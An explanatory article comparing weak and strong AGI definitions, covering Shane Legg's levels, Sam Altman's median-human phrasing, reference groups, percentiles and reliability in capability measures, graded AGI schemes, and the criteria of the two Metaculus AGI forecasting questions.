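# Weak and strong AGI: how the required skill level changes AI forecasts

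## What weak and strong AGI mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at some stated human level. The word "general" distinguishes it from a system with a single skill, such as a program that plays Go. Researchers took up the term in the 2000s, and company heads and forecasting sites now predict when AGI will arrive. Not all of these predictions refer to the same skill level. Some are about a system that matches an ordinary person, and others are about a single system that could match the best physicist, novelist and programmer alive.

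Suppose a company releases a system that answers letters, keeps a small firm's books, picks up a card game it has never seen and learns an office job over a few weeks, each about as well as most adults would. It has never found a new theorem, and its short stories are dull. One observer calls it AGI, while another does not and may still expect AGI to be ten years away. They may agree about every task the system passes or fails. They differ only on how good a system has to be to count as AGI.

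### The two standards

Weak AGI matches the skill of a typical or median person across common cognitive tasks. Strong AGI matches the skill of top human performers across the whole range of human cognition. The system in the example is weak AGI, or close to it, but far from strong AGI.

A strong AGI would have to match the best humans in every field, which no living person can do. People who excel at mathematics rarely write great novels as well, and a strong AGI would have to do both. Definitions that require a system to do "anything a human can do on a computer" set this same standard if taken literally, because the best person at each task is also a human. This is easy to miss because the phrase sounds like a description of normal ability.

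Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive fields. A strong AGI would already be more broadly able than any single person, so the line between the two depends on what counts as "clearly", and people draw it in different places. Takeoff is the passage from AGI to superintelligence, and its length depends on whether it is measured from weak or strong AGI. In a made-up example where weak AGI came in year 0, strong AGI in year 4 and superintelligence in year 6, one forecaster could correctly report a takeoff of six years, counting from weak AGI, and another a takeoff of two years, counting from strong AGI.

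Many of the best-known dates come from Metaculus, a website that combines people's probabilities for dated questions into one forecast. The community median is the date with half of the combined forecast's probability before it and half after it. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the probability. For example, a median of 2032 with an interquartile range of 2029 to 2041 (invented figures again) would mean a one-in-four chance of arrival before 2029 and a one-in-four chance of arrival after 2041 or never. When the range is wide, the median alone gives rather little information.

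### Shane Legg's three levels

Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of the AI company Google DeepMind, puts weak and strong AGI on one scale. He described it to the mathematician Hannah Fry in Google DeepMind's December 2025 interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*.

Legg's lowest level, minimal AGI, corresponds to weak AGI. It means a system that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He argues that a system below this bar would still fail at things we expect of people, so it would seem odd to call it AGI. He also points out that many people would fail a much higher bar, even though we credit people with general intelligence.

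Legg also has a procedure for checking whether a system has reached AGI. The system first attempts a battery of tasks, perhaps thousands of them, for which the testers know how well people typically do. It must pass every one. A team of people then gets a month or two to look for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The team may look inside the system and use any method to find a failure. If they find none, Legg would say that the system is an AGI for most practical purposes.

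Such a test is presumably harder than the word "typical" suggests, because many people would fail at least one task in a battery of thousands, whereas the machine has to pass them all. Machines' abilities are also uneven in ways that people's are not. In the interview, Legg said that the systems of late 2025 could use about 150 languages but were poor at learning new skills over a long period. He also thought they were unreliable at judging which of two cars in a picture is bigger when one is farther away. He expects developers to close such gaps over some years, while the same systems reach professional level and beyond in fields like coding and mathematics. So the first system to meet the lower standard on every task would probably be far above it on many of them.

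Full AGI, the next level, corresponds to strong AGI. It covers the whole range of human cognition, including the ability to develop new theories in physics, compose symphonies and write great literature. Legg distinguishes it from minimal AGI because the builders of a machine that can do what people typically can may not yet know all the "recipes and algorithms" that extraordinary feats require. Anyone who thinks that exceptional minds use the same recipes as ordinary ones, with only more practice or computing power, has less reason to expect a long wait between the two levels. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

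Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the level beyond full AGI. Legg says he has no good definition of it, and that each of his several attempts had a serious problem. He loosely describes it as a system with the generality of an AGI that is somehow far beyond what humans can reach. He leaves open whether it would be far beyond humans at everything, because some tasks may be so computationally hard that even a superintelligence would do them little better than people do.

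Legg cares about how AGI is defined because he meets people who expect it in three years and others who expect it in fifteen or twenty, and he often finds that they define AGI differently than he does. He agrees with some of them about what will happen.

Legg attributes part of the confusion to people defining AGI in different ways. Some define it by its effects, such as a burst of economic growth. Legg defines minimal AGI as the point in history when machines come to belong in roughly the same category as human minds. He does not think reaching it would necessarily revolutionise the world, because the typical person will not invent the successor to quantum theory. A reader who takes "AGI by 2028" to mean a transformed economy by 2028 is therefore combining Legg's date with a different definition.

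### Where the median-human standard came from

The term AGI did not originally specify a skill level. Legg recalls suggesting it to Ben Goertzel, who was planning a book on the old ambition of building machines that can do many different things. Legg meant it as the name of a field of study. Then people online began to ask when AGI would arrive, using the term for a kind of machine, which needs a definition. Legg now thinks he perhaps should have given one. Some years after suggesting the term, he and others learned that Mark Gubrud had already used it in a 1997 paper for a conference on nanotechnology and security. Gubrud had defined it by the cognitive work people do in industry and similar places, which Legg finds close to his own definition. But these workers vary widely in ability, so Gubrud's definition does not specify how good the machine has to be.

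The word "median" seems to owe much of its popularity in discussions of AGI to Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023) quoted him as saying that for him AGI is "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". The profile cited the phrase as an example of Altman being tone-deaf, which is how it became widely known.

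Altman gave this definition before the profile, in a conversation with Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock. Greylock's *OpenAI's Sam Altman AI for the Next Era* dates the conversation to August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. In the video, Greylock's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2022), he equates AGI with a median human and treats learning to figure things out as the most important skill. He reserves "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses all humans combined. This is a much higher threshold than exceeding the best individual in each field, so a takeoff measured to it would be longer.

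IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* has a fuller version of the remark, also from 2022. In this version, AGI can do anything an employer would be happy to have a remote co-worker do behind a computer, including "learning how to go be a doctor" and learning to be a very competent coder. The article places the remark on Lex Fridman's podcast, probably by mistake, since Altman seems to have first appeared there in March 2023. The Hoffman interview is the more likely source.

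The fuller version also shows that the standard is unstable. A median adult probably could not qualify as a doctor. Companies select the people they hire to write software, so the median among those people is well above the median adult. Miessler (2023), in *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, summed up Altman's idea as a fairly intelligent and competent co-worker, which also sounds more capable than the median adult. A forecaster could therefore take either of two standards from Altman's sentence, the ordinary human or the capable professional.

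A comparison with the median person also has to account for training. Most people in the world do not know the rules of chess, but it would be strange to excuse an AGI from learning them. One fix is to compare the system with a median person who has had suitable training, say a month, and to give the system the same instruction. The system would then have to be able to learn a job, but would not need to know every job from the start. This is close to what Altman said about figuring things out, and to Legg's complaint that the systems of 2025 were weak at learning over time.

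Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected to the phrase for a different reason. IBTimes UK reported that he called the comparison of AI with median or average humans "a bit offensive". That objection doesn't affect how useful the median is as a yardstick. The consulting firm McKinsey used the same yardstick in 2023 when it predicted that AI would perform at the median human level by 2030.

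Altman distinguished the two levels in his predictions. In The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*, he expects AI to take over average services first, while human experts continue to outperform machines in their own fields. By January 2025 he was also speaking of levels instead of a single threshold. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes his hope that levels would give a more specific idea of progress than asking whether something is AGI.

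### Other meanings of "weak" and "strong"

The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* for a distinction unrelated to skill. Weak AI is the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and understands things. Searle argued against strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His replies convince people outside the room that he understands Chinese, although he understands none of it.

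If Searle is right, no level of performance shows that a machine has a mind. Even if a strong AGI matched the best people in every field, he could still deny that it understood anything. Conversely, a machine with a mind but very modest abilities would vindicate strong AI without being even a weak AGI. AGI forecasts concern what systems can do, not whether they have minds.

A five-step scale that has circulated in online discussion since 2025 is more troublesome in practice, because it uses "weak AGI" and "strong AGI" for lower skill levels than the definitions above. The lowest step, "baby AGI", can solve unfamiliar problems at a level well within the human range, though perhaps below average. "Weak AGI" has human-level reasoning but may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning. "Strong AGI" can do everything an average person can do on a computer, which is close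 to weak AGI as defined above. A system as capable as the best humans is called "weak ASI", and one far above them "strong ASI".

| What the system can do | Standard defined above | Legg's scale | Five-step scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve new problems, perhaps below the average person's level | no name | no name | baby AGI |
| Reason at human level, with gaps in memory, perception or learning | no name | no name | weak AGI |
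| Do what a typical person can do | weak AGI | minimal AGI | strong AGI |
| Match the best people across human cognition | strong AGI | full AGI | weak ASI |
| Go far beyond the best people | superintelligence | ASI | strong ASI |

One argument for such low thresholds is that people are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that nearly all of them fail doesn't fit the term. Another is that if the first named milestone is genius in every field, the public could keep hearing that a system is "not AGI", and so pay it little attention, until very late.

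Opponents reply that most of humanity's power comes from things most humans cannot do. They think people who spent years reading warnings about AGI will naturally take the word to mean the dangerous systems in those warnings. This has some merit as a description of how readers understand the term. It is weaker as history, because one of the best-known warnings, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is about systems well above the human level.

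Another objection to any checklist, whatever skill level it requires, is that general intelligence is the ability to work out how to do things one does not yet know how to do, so mastering a long list of tasks is at best indirect evidence of it. Legg's second stage partly answers this objection, because the system cannot prepare for tasks that the team has not yet thought of.

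## How a definition sets the required skill level

"Human level" is a usable test only if its definition specifies five things: the reference group (which people the system has to match), the required percentile (what share of them it has to beat), the breadth (how many kinds of task it has to do), the training (how much the people or the system may prepare before the test), and the reliability (how often the system may fail). Most published definitions specify two or three of these, and readers fill in the others, usually without noticing.

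### Reference group and percentile

Suppose that on a test of translating business letters from English into French, scored out of 100, the median adult in the world scores 0, the median person who speaks both languages scores 60, and the median professional translator scores 85. A system that scores 70 beats the median adult and the median bilingual but not the median translator. Each of these people is the "median human" of a different reference group.

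*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares a system only with "skilled adults", meaning adults who already have the relevant skill. For example, it would judge a system's English writing against adults who are literate and fluent in English. The rarer the skill, the more this rule raises the required skill level. If one adult in 1,000 can read a chest X-ray competently, the median of that group is at the 99.95th percentile of all adults. For a skill that nearly all adults have, such as following a recipe, the rule makes little difference.

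Even people who state the reference group carefully can lose track of it. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert", which should mean better than 90% of people who can draw. But they justify the rating by saying it makes better pictures than most people can draw, and most people can't draw well. Shane Legg co-authored both their paper and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which defines AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with the 50th-percentile level of Morris and colleagues. That level counts only people who have the relevant skill, so the two medians differ on every task that takes years to learn.

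In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that AI researchers often compare systems with people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students and online workers, and propose using the whole world population instead. On their scale, the difficulty of a question is −log_B(p), where p is the share of humanity that would answer it correctly and B is a base estimated for each ability. With B = 10, a question that one person in ten could answer has difficulty 1, and one that one person in a hundred could answer has difficulty 2. Nobody has given such questions to a random sample of humanity, so they use a language model to extrapolate from groups who did take the tests, allowing for factors such as age, schooling and forgetting. They report small errors when they predict a full sample's results from part of it, but the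 extrapolation from those samples to everyone alive is much harder to check.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, use an intermediate group, a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Any of these groups could be reasonable for some purpose, but problems arise when a claim doesn't state which one it uses. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this as the decisive weakness of definitions based on human performance, because whoever makes the claim can choose a favourable comparison without saying so.

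The required percentile determines the score an AI must reach. Among the bilinguals in the translation test, the 50th percentile might be a score of 60, the 90th a score of 85 and the best score in the world 99. Even the 99th percentile can be well below the best. In mathematics, the top 1% of educated adults probably includes many engineers and schoolteachers who have never proved anything new, whereas strong AGI would have to match the leading research mathematicians.

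Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest scorer in their sample, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. One Fields medallist in the sample would greatly raise the maximum in mathematics but barely change the 99th percentile. An ordinary sample will miss the best people, so a tester who wants to know whether a system matches them has to recruit them specifically.

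### Breadth, training and reliability

A definition also has to specify how many tasks the system must do at the required level. Morris and colleagues treat this as a separate axis from performance, so a chess program can be superhuman and narrow while a chatbot is mediocre and general. To reach one of their general levels, a system must perform at that level on "most" cognitive tasks. They don't put a number on "most", but they expect it to be a very high share, though probably not 100%, because generally intelligent people also fail at some things.

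A definition can grade breadth alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that grades a system by the number and variety of tasks it masters. A system at the top level can do the full range of human cognitive tasks. The scheme sets no percentile, so the top level could require mediocre or brilliant performance, depending on what "master" means.

The result also depends on how testers group tasks. Burnell and colleagues sort their tasks into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compute one score for each. A system that does very badly on a third of the memory tasks and excels at the others might still beat the median person in memory, but it would fail Legg's procedure, which requires a pass on every task. Testers who can add or remove tasks after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict.

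Training can make the test harder or easier for the machine. A month of French lessons would raise the median adult's score, which the machine is measured against. Exposure to the test questions during the machine's own training makes the test easier. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2023 that beating untrained people on material the machine had largely memorised might not tell us much. Burnell and colleagues propose private questions for this reason, and would also give people and systems the same instructions, examples and access to tools.

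Genewein and colleagues point out that people can do more with better technology, so the human performance used for comparison changes as tools improve. In the extreme case, people could pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answers. Forecasters can avoid this problem by fixing a date, for example by comparing future systems with professionals as they performed in 2025. The software around a model also affects its score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

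Finally, Burnell and colleagues warn that a system's results can vary wildly across repeated attempts at the same task, especially when the task has many steps. A tester therefore has to decide whether to count the average attempt, the best one or the worst one. This choice matters most for long projects. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time and never repairs a mistake will complete a 50-step project correctly in only 36% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will do so in 95%.

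METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines AGI in its short overview *AGI* as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. This implies high reliability, or at least an ability to notice and fix errors, but the definition doesn't give a success rate. METR does specify one when it measures AI systems. In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos could succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts about three hours. The tasks would have to be shorter for the model to succeed 99% of the time.

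### Why few people are at the median in everything

Half of all people are above the median in any one skill, but which people are in that half varies from skill to skill. A system at or above the median in every skill would therefore resemble fewer than half of all people.

If ten skills were independent, a person's chance of being above the median in all ten would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. But people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. If every pair of skills correlates at 0.5 and the scores are jointly normal (the multi-skill version of the bell curve), the chance rises to 1 in 11.

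The second figure has a short proof. Let a person's score in skill i be (G + E_i)/√2, where G is a general ability shared by all ten skills and E_i is specific to one skill. All eleven quantities are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, so the correlation between any two skills is 0.5. The person is above the median in skill i when E_i is greater than −G. Since −G follows the same bell curve as every E_i, −G and the ten E_i are eleven independent draws from one distribution, and each is equally likely to be the smallest. The person is above the median in all ten skills when −G is the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

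The same model gives the chances for higher percentiles, although the lower two figures in the right-hand column take numerical integration.

| Required level in all ten skills | If the skills are independent | If every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 1 person in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| Above the 90th percentile | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 620 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 1 in 100 billion billion | about 1 in 100,000 |

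The result depends heavily on the correlation, and nobody knows its value for "all cognitive tasks". Skills that need years of training may correlate weakly because time spent on one leaves less for the others. The bottom row is a rough estimate at best, because it also depends on the bell curve holding at the extremes.

Requiring more skills also makes a definition harder to meet. With n skills correlated at 0.5, the chance of being above the median in all of them is 1 in n + 1. With 1,000 such tasks, 1 person in 1,001 would qualify, and Legg's battery might have several thousand. Requiring only nine of the ten skills raises the chance from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 93 if the skills are independent, and from 1 in 11 to 2 in 11 if they are correlated. So it matters that Morris and colleagues don't specify what "most" means.

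A person with median skill at everything would be unusual, and nobody is the best at everything. Both weak and strong AGI are composites of many people, typical ones for weak AGI and exceptional ones for strong AGI.

### Four graded schemes

Four schemes come up often in discussions of AGI, and each combines the settings differently. The table includes the levels needed to compare weak and strong AGI.

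| Scheme and level | Reference group | Required skill | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | adults who have the skill | 50th percentile | most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills |
| Same scheme: Expert AGI | adults who have the skill | 90th percentile | same |
| Same scheme: Exceptional AGI | adults who have the skill | 99th percentile | same |
| *A Definition of AGI*: score of 100% | well-educated adults | proficiency on every tested ability, with no percentile | ten cognitive abilities |
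| Aguirre: human-competitive | average humans | average level, sometimes higher | a broad range of tasks |
| Aguirre: expert-competitive | human experts | expert level | most tasks, with limited autonomy |
| Aguirre: full AGI | top human experts | expert level or beyond | roughly all intellectual tasks |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | professionals in each occupation | above the 90th percentile | at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |

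Morris and colleagues also define an "Emerging" level below these, for systems that equal or slightly exceed an unskilled person, and a "Superhuman" level above them, for systems that outperform everyone. They think Legg's definition fits their Competent level. They place the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter (systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work") at the Exceptional level. The charter gives no percentile, so this placement is an interpretation. A reader who took the definition to mean outperforming the average worker would place it two levels lower.

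*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this with ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. Graders may test each ability with the best tests available at the time, so the definition does not depend on a fixed set of questions.

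GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but zero for long-term memory storage, because it could not keep learning from experience. These were still the newest scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' website in August 2026. The scores are not percentiles, so GPT-5's result does not mean it outperformed 57% of people. The total can also hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% with no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores.

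Adam Khoja, who co-wrote that definition, uses a slightly lower threshold in his forecast. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he gives a 50% chance that a company will release a system that scores above 95% by the end of 2028. Each ability contributes at most 10% to the score, so such a system would need more than half marks in every one. It could still have weaknesses, but it could not completely lack memory.

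The bar of "a well-educated adult" is high. The sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many graduates would miss at least one of those. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas, not simply someone with a degree. But the definition doesn't require the combined expertise of all educated people. The required skill level is above that of weak AGI and far below that of strong AGI.

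Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of Metaculus, defines his AGI levels in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*. His table lists "AGI [weak]" as another term for the human-competitive level and puts it at the skill of an average human, but his main text puts it at that of a typical professional. His examples of this level are OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, neither of which could have learned an office job over several months as an ordinary employee does. His lowest level is easier to reach than Legg's minimal AGI because it covers a broad range of tasks, not everything people can typically do. His full AGI is the same as strong AGI, and he compares it to a large group of top experts combined.

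The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and successful forecasters about AI, sets a high bar for AGI on nearly every criterion. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to be commercially available, to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, and to cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The cost limit is unrelated to skill, but it could delay AGI's arrival under this definition by years if the first capable systems are expensive.

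A system that met this bar would still not quite be strong AGI, because up to a tenth of the professionals in an occupation could be better than it, and it could fail at a tenth of the tasks. But no person is in the top tenth of lawyers, actuaries and programmers at once, let alone of every office profession. A footnote to the same article describes the bar differently, as exceeding "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That wording is stricter about the percentile, vaguer about breadth, and omits the cost limit. A forecaster using the footnote should expect a later date than one using the full criteria, unless cost is the main obstacle.

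Surveys often use a lower bar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes high-level machine intelligence as AI able to do the work of most professions no worse than "a typical human". The phrase presumably means a typical member of each profession, since a typical human cannot carry out most professions at all. The paper also describes strong AGI under the name "top human-expert dominating AI", which matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

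### Whether AGI should include the average person

The main argument for a low bar is that a definition of general intelligence should not exclude most people. But a definition of weak AGI that requires median skill in every common task would also exclude most people, because most are below the median in at least one. Someone who takes the argument seriously should allow some failures, or grade the ability to learn new things instead of counting skills. Morris and colleagues adopt a version of the first option by not requiring 100% of the tasks.

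The argument for a high bar is that machines need abilities most people lack before they can transform science or endanger humanity. A machine that knows as much chemistry as a typical adult won't design a drug. Morris and colleagues associate large-scale job losses with their Expert level and think the most extreme risks are most likely to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, though they think even Competent AGI might bring rapid social change. METR sets the bar at expert level in a document about AGI's possible impacts.

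*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects both positions. It argues that people differ too much in culture, education and access to tools for "human level" to mean anything precise. It adds that humans are not general in any formal sense, because their abilities fit a narrow range of circumstances. On this view, human-level intelligence is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. That may be right as theory, but most forecasters need a sociological comparison, because they want to know when machines will be able to do what particular groups of people do now. They can ask this without a theory of intelligence.

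Part of the dispute is only about names. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for AGI at median human skill, and say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. They mainly use that term, though, for systems that outperform large groups of experts, a higher bar than outperforming the best individuals. METR would call the broad expert system AGI, so both could expect the same system in the same year but describe it as a different milestone.

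Dangerous or scientifically important abilities may arrive before strong AGI. Genewein and colleagues expect the first median-level AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. A system might surpass most biologists years before it reaches the median at its last skill, which could be something harmless like following the plot of a film. This weakens both the claim that a system that meets only a low bar is harmless and the claim that people should start to worry only when a system meets a high one.

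Marcus objects both to how low Legg's definition sets the bar and to the change from earlier definitions. In 2023 Legg wrote on X that by AGI he meant "better than typical human performance" on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and that it was not too far off. Marcus replied that this subtle redefinition dramatically moved the goalposts, like lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. About eighteen months earlier, he had defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to or beyond those of humans. He had also offered Elon Musk a bet with five tests. Ordinary people could pass three of them, such as understanding a film, but not the other two, which were writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and converting mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Marcus says that the field generally found these criteria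 reasonable.

Legg had anticipated the complaint in the same post. He said that if people now wanted a bar that most humans wouldn't pass, this only showed how much progress AI had made. Morris and colleagues, with Legg among them, trace the wording about what people can typically do to his earlier work, citing a text from 2008. If they are right, Legg did not invent the standard in 2023, although his co-authorship means this evidence is not fully independent. The book that gave AGI its name, which Burnell and colleagues quote, described systems that solve complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve new ones, but it did not specify a percentile. The early record therefore contains no agreed skill level that Legg could have lowered, but it does support Marcus's insistence that AGI should cope with new things.

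Marcus's best argument is about reliability rather than percentiles. He wrote that nobody would buy a calculator because it was better at arithmetic than the average person, or even the best person. People expect it to be right every time. He wanted an AGI to do what it is asked when it can, and to recognise and decline what it cannot do. A definition could require this reliability and still use the typical person as the standard for everything else. Legg's later proposal to let a team search for failures partly meets this requirement. In 2025 Marcus co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which deducts marks for making things up and does not require the system to beat the best human at anything.

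## What the two Metaculus questions require

The two best-known AGI questions on Metaculus each use a list of four tests instead of a definition like those above. The answer to each is the date on which the public first learns of a single AI system that can pass all four. The weak question (number 3479) is about the first "weakly general AI system", and the strong question (number 5121) is about the first "general AI system". The lists differ in the kinds of test they include, not just in their pass marks. A Turing test is the only kind of test on both lists, and the strong list includes a task for a robot.

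### The weak question

The weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened on 18 January 2020. Its current page lists the author only as Anthony, presumably Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre. An older version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has the full criteria and describes all four tests as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human".

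One of the four is a Turing test, in which judges exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The system must "reliably" pass a test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest that ended after 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the 2018 final, which had four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one chatbot and one person for 25 minutes, and a chatbot had to fool half of the four judges to win silver. Metaculus administrators have said they take the requirement to mean an adversarial test, where reasonably well-informed judges try to expose the machine.

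This test sets no human percentile for the machine to reach, because it measures whether judges mistake the machine for a person. Too much ability can even hurt the machine's chances. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the lesser bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that a chatbot that knew the exact population of Norway would not seem very human. It is also unclear what "reliably" means here. If a machine imitated people perfectly, each judge would have an even chance of choosing wrongly. Silver requires fooling at least two of the four judges, which happens in 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations of verdicts, so even a perfect imitator would win silver only about 69% of the time.

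The language test is a Winograd schema challenge, which consists of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "Anna lent Maria an umbrella because she had a spare one", "she" is Anna. If the ending changes to "because she was getting wet", "she" is Maria. Grammar doesn't show who "she" is, so the reader has to know something about umbrellas. The system must get 90% right on a robust set of such questions, such as WinoGrande, on which people score 90% or more. Each question has two possible answers, so a system that knew 80% of the answers and guessed the rest would average 90%. The pass mark is probably at or slightly below the level of a typical fluent reader, though a share of correct answers doesn't directly give a percentile.

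In mathematics, the system must reach the 75th percentile on the SAT, an American university admissions exam, working from images of the pages. In 2016, this required a score of 600 out of 800. The system is compared with students who sat the exam in the same year. Most of them hope to go to university, so they are probably better at mathematics than the average person their age.

Three-quarters of SAT candidates score below this mark, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a typical graduate would find it easy. If graduates came only from the top half of SAT candidates in mathematics, the median graduate would have scored at the 75th percentile, and half of all graduates would have missed the mark. Real universities select less strictly, and many graduates have forgotten their school mathematics.

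The SAT test also requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, a condition unrelated to skill. Developers rarely publish what they train on, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten. A system could therefore answer every question correctly and still not qualify. At least one later quotation of the criteria leaves the limit out, so Metaculus may have dropped it.

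The last test is the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an explorer collects keys and avoids traps in an underground pyramid. The system must learn the game from the screen image and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The game is hard for programs that learn by trial and error because it awards points only after long sequences of correct moves. In Atari research, programs have commonly had 200 million frames of play, or about 926 hours at normal speed. Many adults could probably explore all the rooms with 100 hours of practice, which is two and a half working weeks, but it is unclear what share of them would.

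One "unified" system has to pass all four tests. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of four specialised programs. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in words while it plays.

A public demonstration would settle the question, and so would a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system can pass. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. The answer is the date someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judges decide later. The true date could therefore have already passed while people are still forecasting it.

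### How it came to be called "weakly general"

Metaculus originally presented this as a question about AGI. The older page defines "an artificial general intelligence" as a system that passes the four tests, though it also says that AGI is hard to define precisely and that the tests set an "arguably somewhat lower bar" than a separate Metaculus question on human-machine intelligence parity.

In spring 2022 people were still reporting the result as the forecast date of the first AGI. The new title existed by January 2023, when it appeared in Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023). Metaculus probably changed it because the strong question had opened in the meantime and because users had complained that the word AGI implied more than the four tests required.

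A March 2023 copy of Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) has the new title and defines "AI system" instead of AGI, but the wording of the four tests is unchanged from the original. A "Metaculus AGI forecast" quoted in a 2021 article may therefore be a forecast of what Metaculus now calls weakly general AI.

### The strong question

The strong question opened in August 2020. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has a market called *When will the first general AI system be devised* that reproduces an older version of the question's criteria. In that version, the four tests are "completable by at least some humans". This is a much weaker claim than the one about the typical graduate, and it seems to apply to each test separately, since probably nobody could pass all four.

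The Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio as well as text. The judges have instructions to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants. One successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed. The criteria don't set a minimum number of judges the machine has to fool, but a later Metaculus question about a similar test requires at least half of the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants.

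The robotics test requires the system to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car from 1979, or something equivalent. The system gets instructions written for people and suitable robot arms or hands. Again, one demonstration is enough. A patient hobbyist can build such a kit, so the test doesn't require exceptional human skill. It does require dexterity, which isn't part of weak or strong AGI because both concern cognitive tasks. A system could match the best people in every cognitive field and still fail because its robot hands were too clumsy.

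The strong question measures breadth of knowledge with a multiple-choice test now known as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the test in September 2020. They found that online workers without special training answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, and estimated that experts would answer 89.8% correctly. For the expert estimate, they used the 95th-percentile scores of people who take the underlying exams, such as the American medical licensing exam, and guessed where they had no figures. The strong question requires an average of 90%, which is therefore roughly the level of a 95th-percentile candidate in every subject.

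The older criteria also required at least 75% in each subject. The March 2026 version, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, drops this minimum and keeps only the 90% average. A system could now score 60% in ten subjects and still pass by averaging about 96.4% in the other 47. The change makes the test easier for a system with uneven skills.

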